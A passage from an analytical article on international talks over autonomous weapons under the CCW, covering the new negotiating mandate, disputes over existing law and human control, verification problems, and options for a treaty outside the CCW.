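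Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus. At the end, the group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay in banning autonomous weapons that target people.

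Switzerland has a point, since the group previously had to list elements and now has to write an instrument. But any party can still block the text in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion "will not solve any outstanding issues", and nothing in the new mandate makes the objectors more likely to give way.

### Whether existing law is enough

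Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. In September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

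The Red Cross agrees that existing law restricts autonomous weapons, but argues that the law doesn't provide all the answers. One difficult question is how much time may pass between a commander's judgement and the strike. The law requires commanders to check that a target is military and to cancel an attack if it turns out not to be. But someone who launches an autonomous drone may not know which object it will hit, or when, and may be unable to call it back.

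A defender of existing law can reply that a soldier can't call back an artillery shell either, and that sending such a drone into a crowded city without adequate precautions is already illegal. That reply covers the extreme cases but leaves unclear whether a commander may lawfully order a two-hour search of a half-empty village. Austria fears that each country will answer such questions differently.

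The Red Cross cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as an example of how a specific rule can help. States agreed to the ban before the weapons became common. Existing law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but the ban settled how that general rule applied to blinding lasers. The group's draft clarifies less, because many of its prohibitions repeat existing law. If a treaty did no more than that, Russia could fairly call it redundant, so the case for a new treaty depends largely on the additions the Red Cross wants.

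### What counts as control

Campaigners and the Red Cross still demand "meaningful human control". The December draft instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable or destroy itself.

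Such a list is easier to apply than a definition. Suppose one drone may search two square kilometres of open country for 20 minutes and attack once, while another may search a city for 12 hours and attack 30 times. Nobody approves individual attacks in either case, but the first drone's commander has much more control over what happens.

The draft uses the word "context-appropriate" instead of setting numerical limits. This is reasonable, since a limit that suits a mine-hunting vessel would make no sense for a drone over a city. But the word leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Turkey stated that the references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control. If every government decides for itself what control means, it will be hard to show that any of them has broken the rule.

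Even a strict definition of autonomous weapons would leave out most of the software used in Gaza and Iran. The draft covers weapons that engage targets without a person's intervention, so it excludes software that gives an officer names to approve, even if the officer approves one every 20 seconds. The draft's measure against automation bias also applies only to autonomous weapons.

### Checking software that can change overnight

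Under the December draft, each state would have its own lawyers review its weapons and its own institutions investigate possible violations, and it could choose to share its review practices with other states. The draft does not provide for inspectors, and Turkey put on record that the final report should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

Inspections would be difficult. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, 50 of which contain forbidden targeting software. Inspectors who examine 60 drones at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one violation. But if the army can delete the software an hour before the inspectors arrive and reinstall it the next day, the inspectors will find nothing.

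In den Bosch's reading of the definition helps inspectors a little, because they would not need to prove what orders the operators had received. They would still need to know what the drone could do after its next update. Hardware is harder to hide than software, but the small computers that recognise targets can also navigate by terrain or follow a target that a person has marked, so banning them would rule out many weapons that the treaty would allow.

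States could instead check compliance after an attack. A treaty might require each weapon to keep a tamper-resistant record of who or what selected the target. Ukrainian investigators learned a lot from the unencrypted memory of Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, but an army that expected an investigation could encrypt or erase the memory. A duty to keep records would put some of the burden of proof on the army that used the weapon. Traceability, one of the terms that disappeared in September, would have been a natural basis for this duty.

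Frequent updates also complicate each state's own checks. The December draft calls for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets or what effects it has. In January, some participants worried about AI systems that developers update continuously. Such updates also complicate the Pentagon's senior review.

### Votes in New York and a treaty outside the CCW

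No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. On 6 November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the third year running. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 156 states voted for it, 5 voted against and 8 abstained.

The resolution isn't binding and asks for little. It called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", so the majority voted to support talks in which any party has a veto. The previous year's resolution led to consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended, but the new one only encouraged "further exchanges". The campaign was disappointed that it didn't launch treaty negotiations. The 156 votes therefore don't show that as many states would sign a treaty.

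Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. The General Assembly could start the process, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Or a group of willing states could invite others to join them, as happened with landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. In such negotiations, a majority could ban weapons that target people and restore the paragraph on transfers. Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive" in September, and Britain considered the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject.

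The United States, Russia and China have joined none of those three treaties, and they would probably stay out of a strict one on autonomous weapons too. Members could still stop their own companies from selling such weapons to warlords, and the stigma might deter some governments that never joined. But the treaty would do less to limit an arms race between countries that had not signed. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia. Ukraine would face a similar choice over autonomous drones if it joined a ban and Russia did not.
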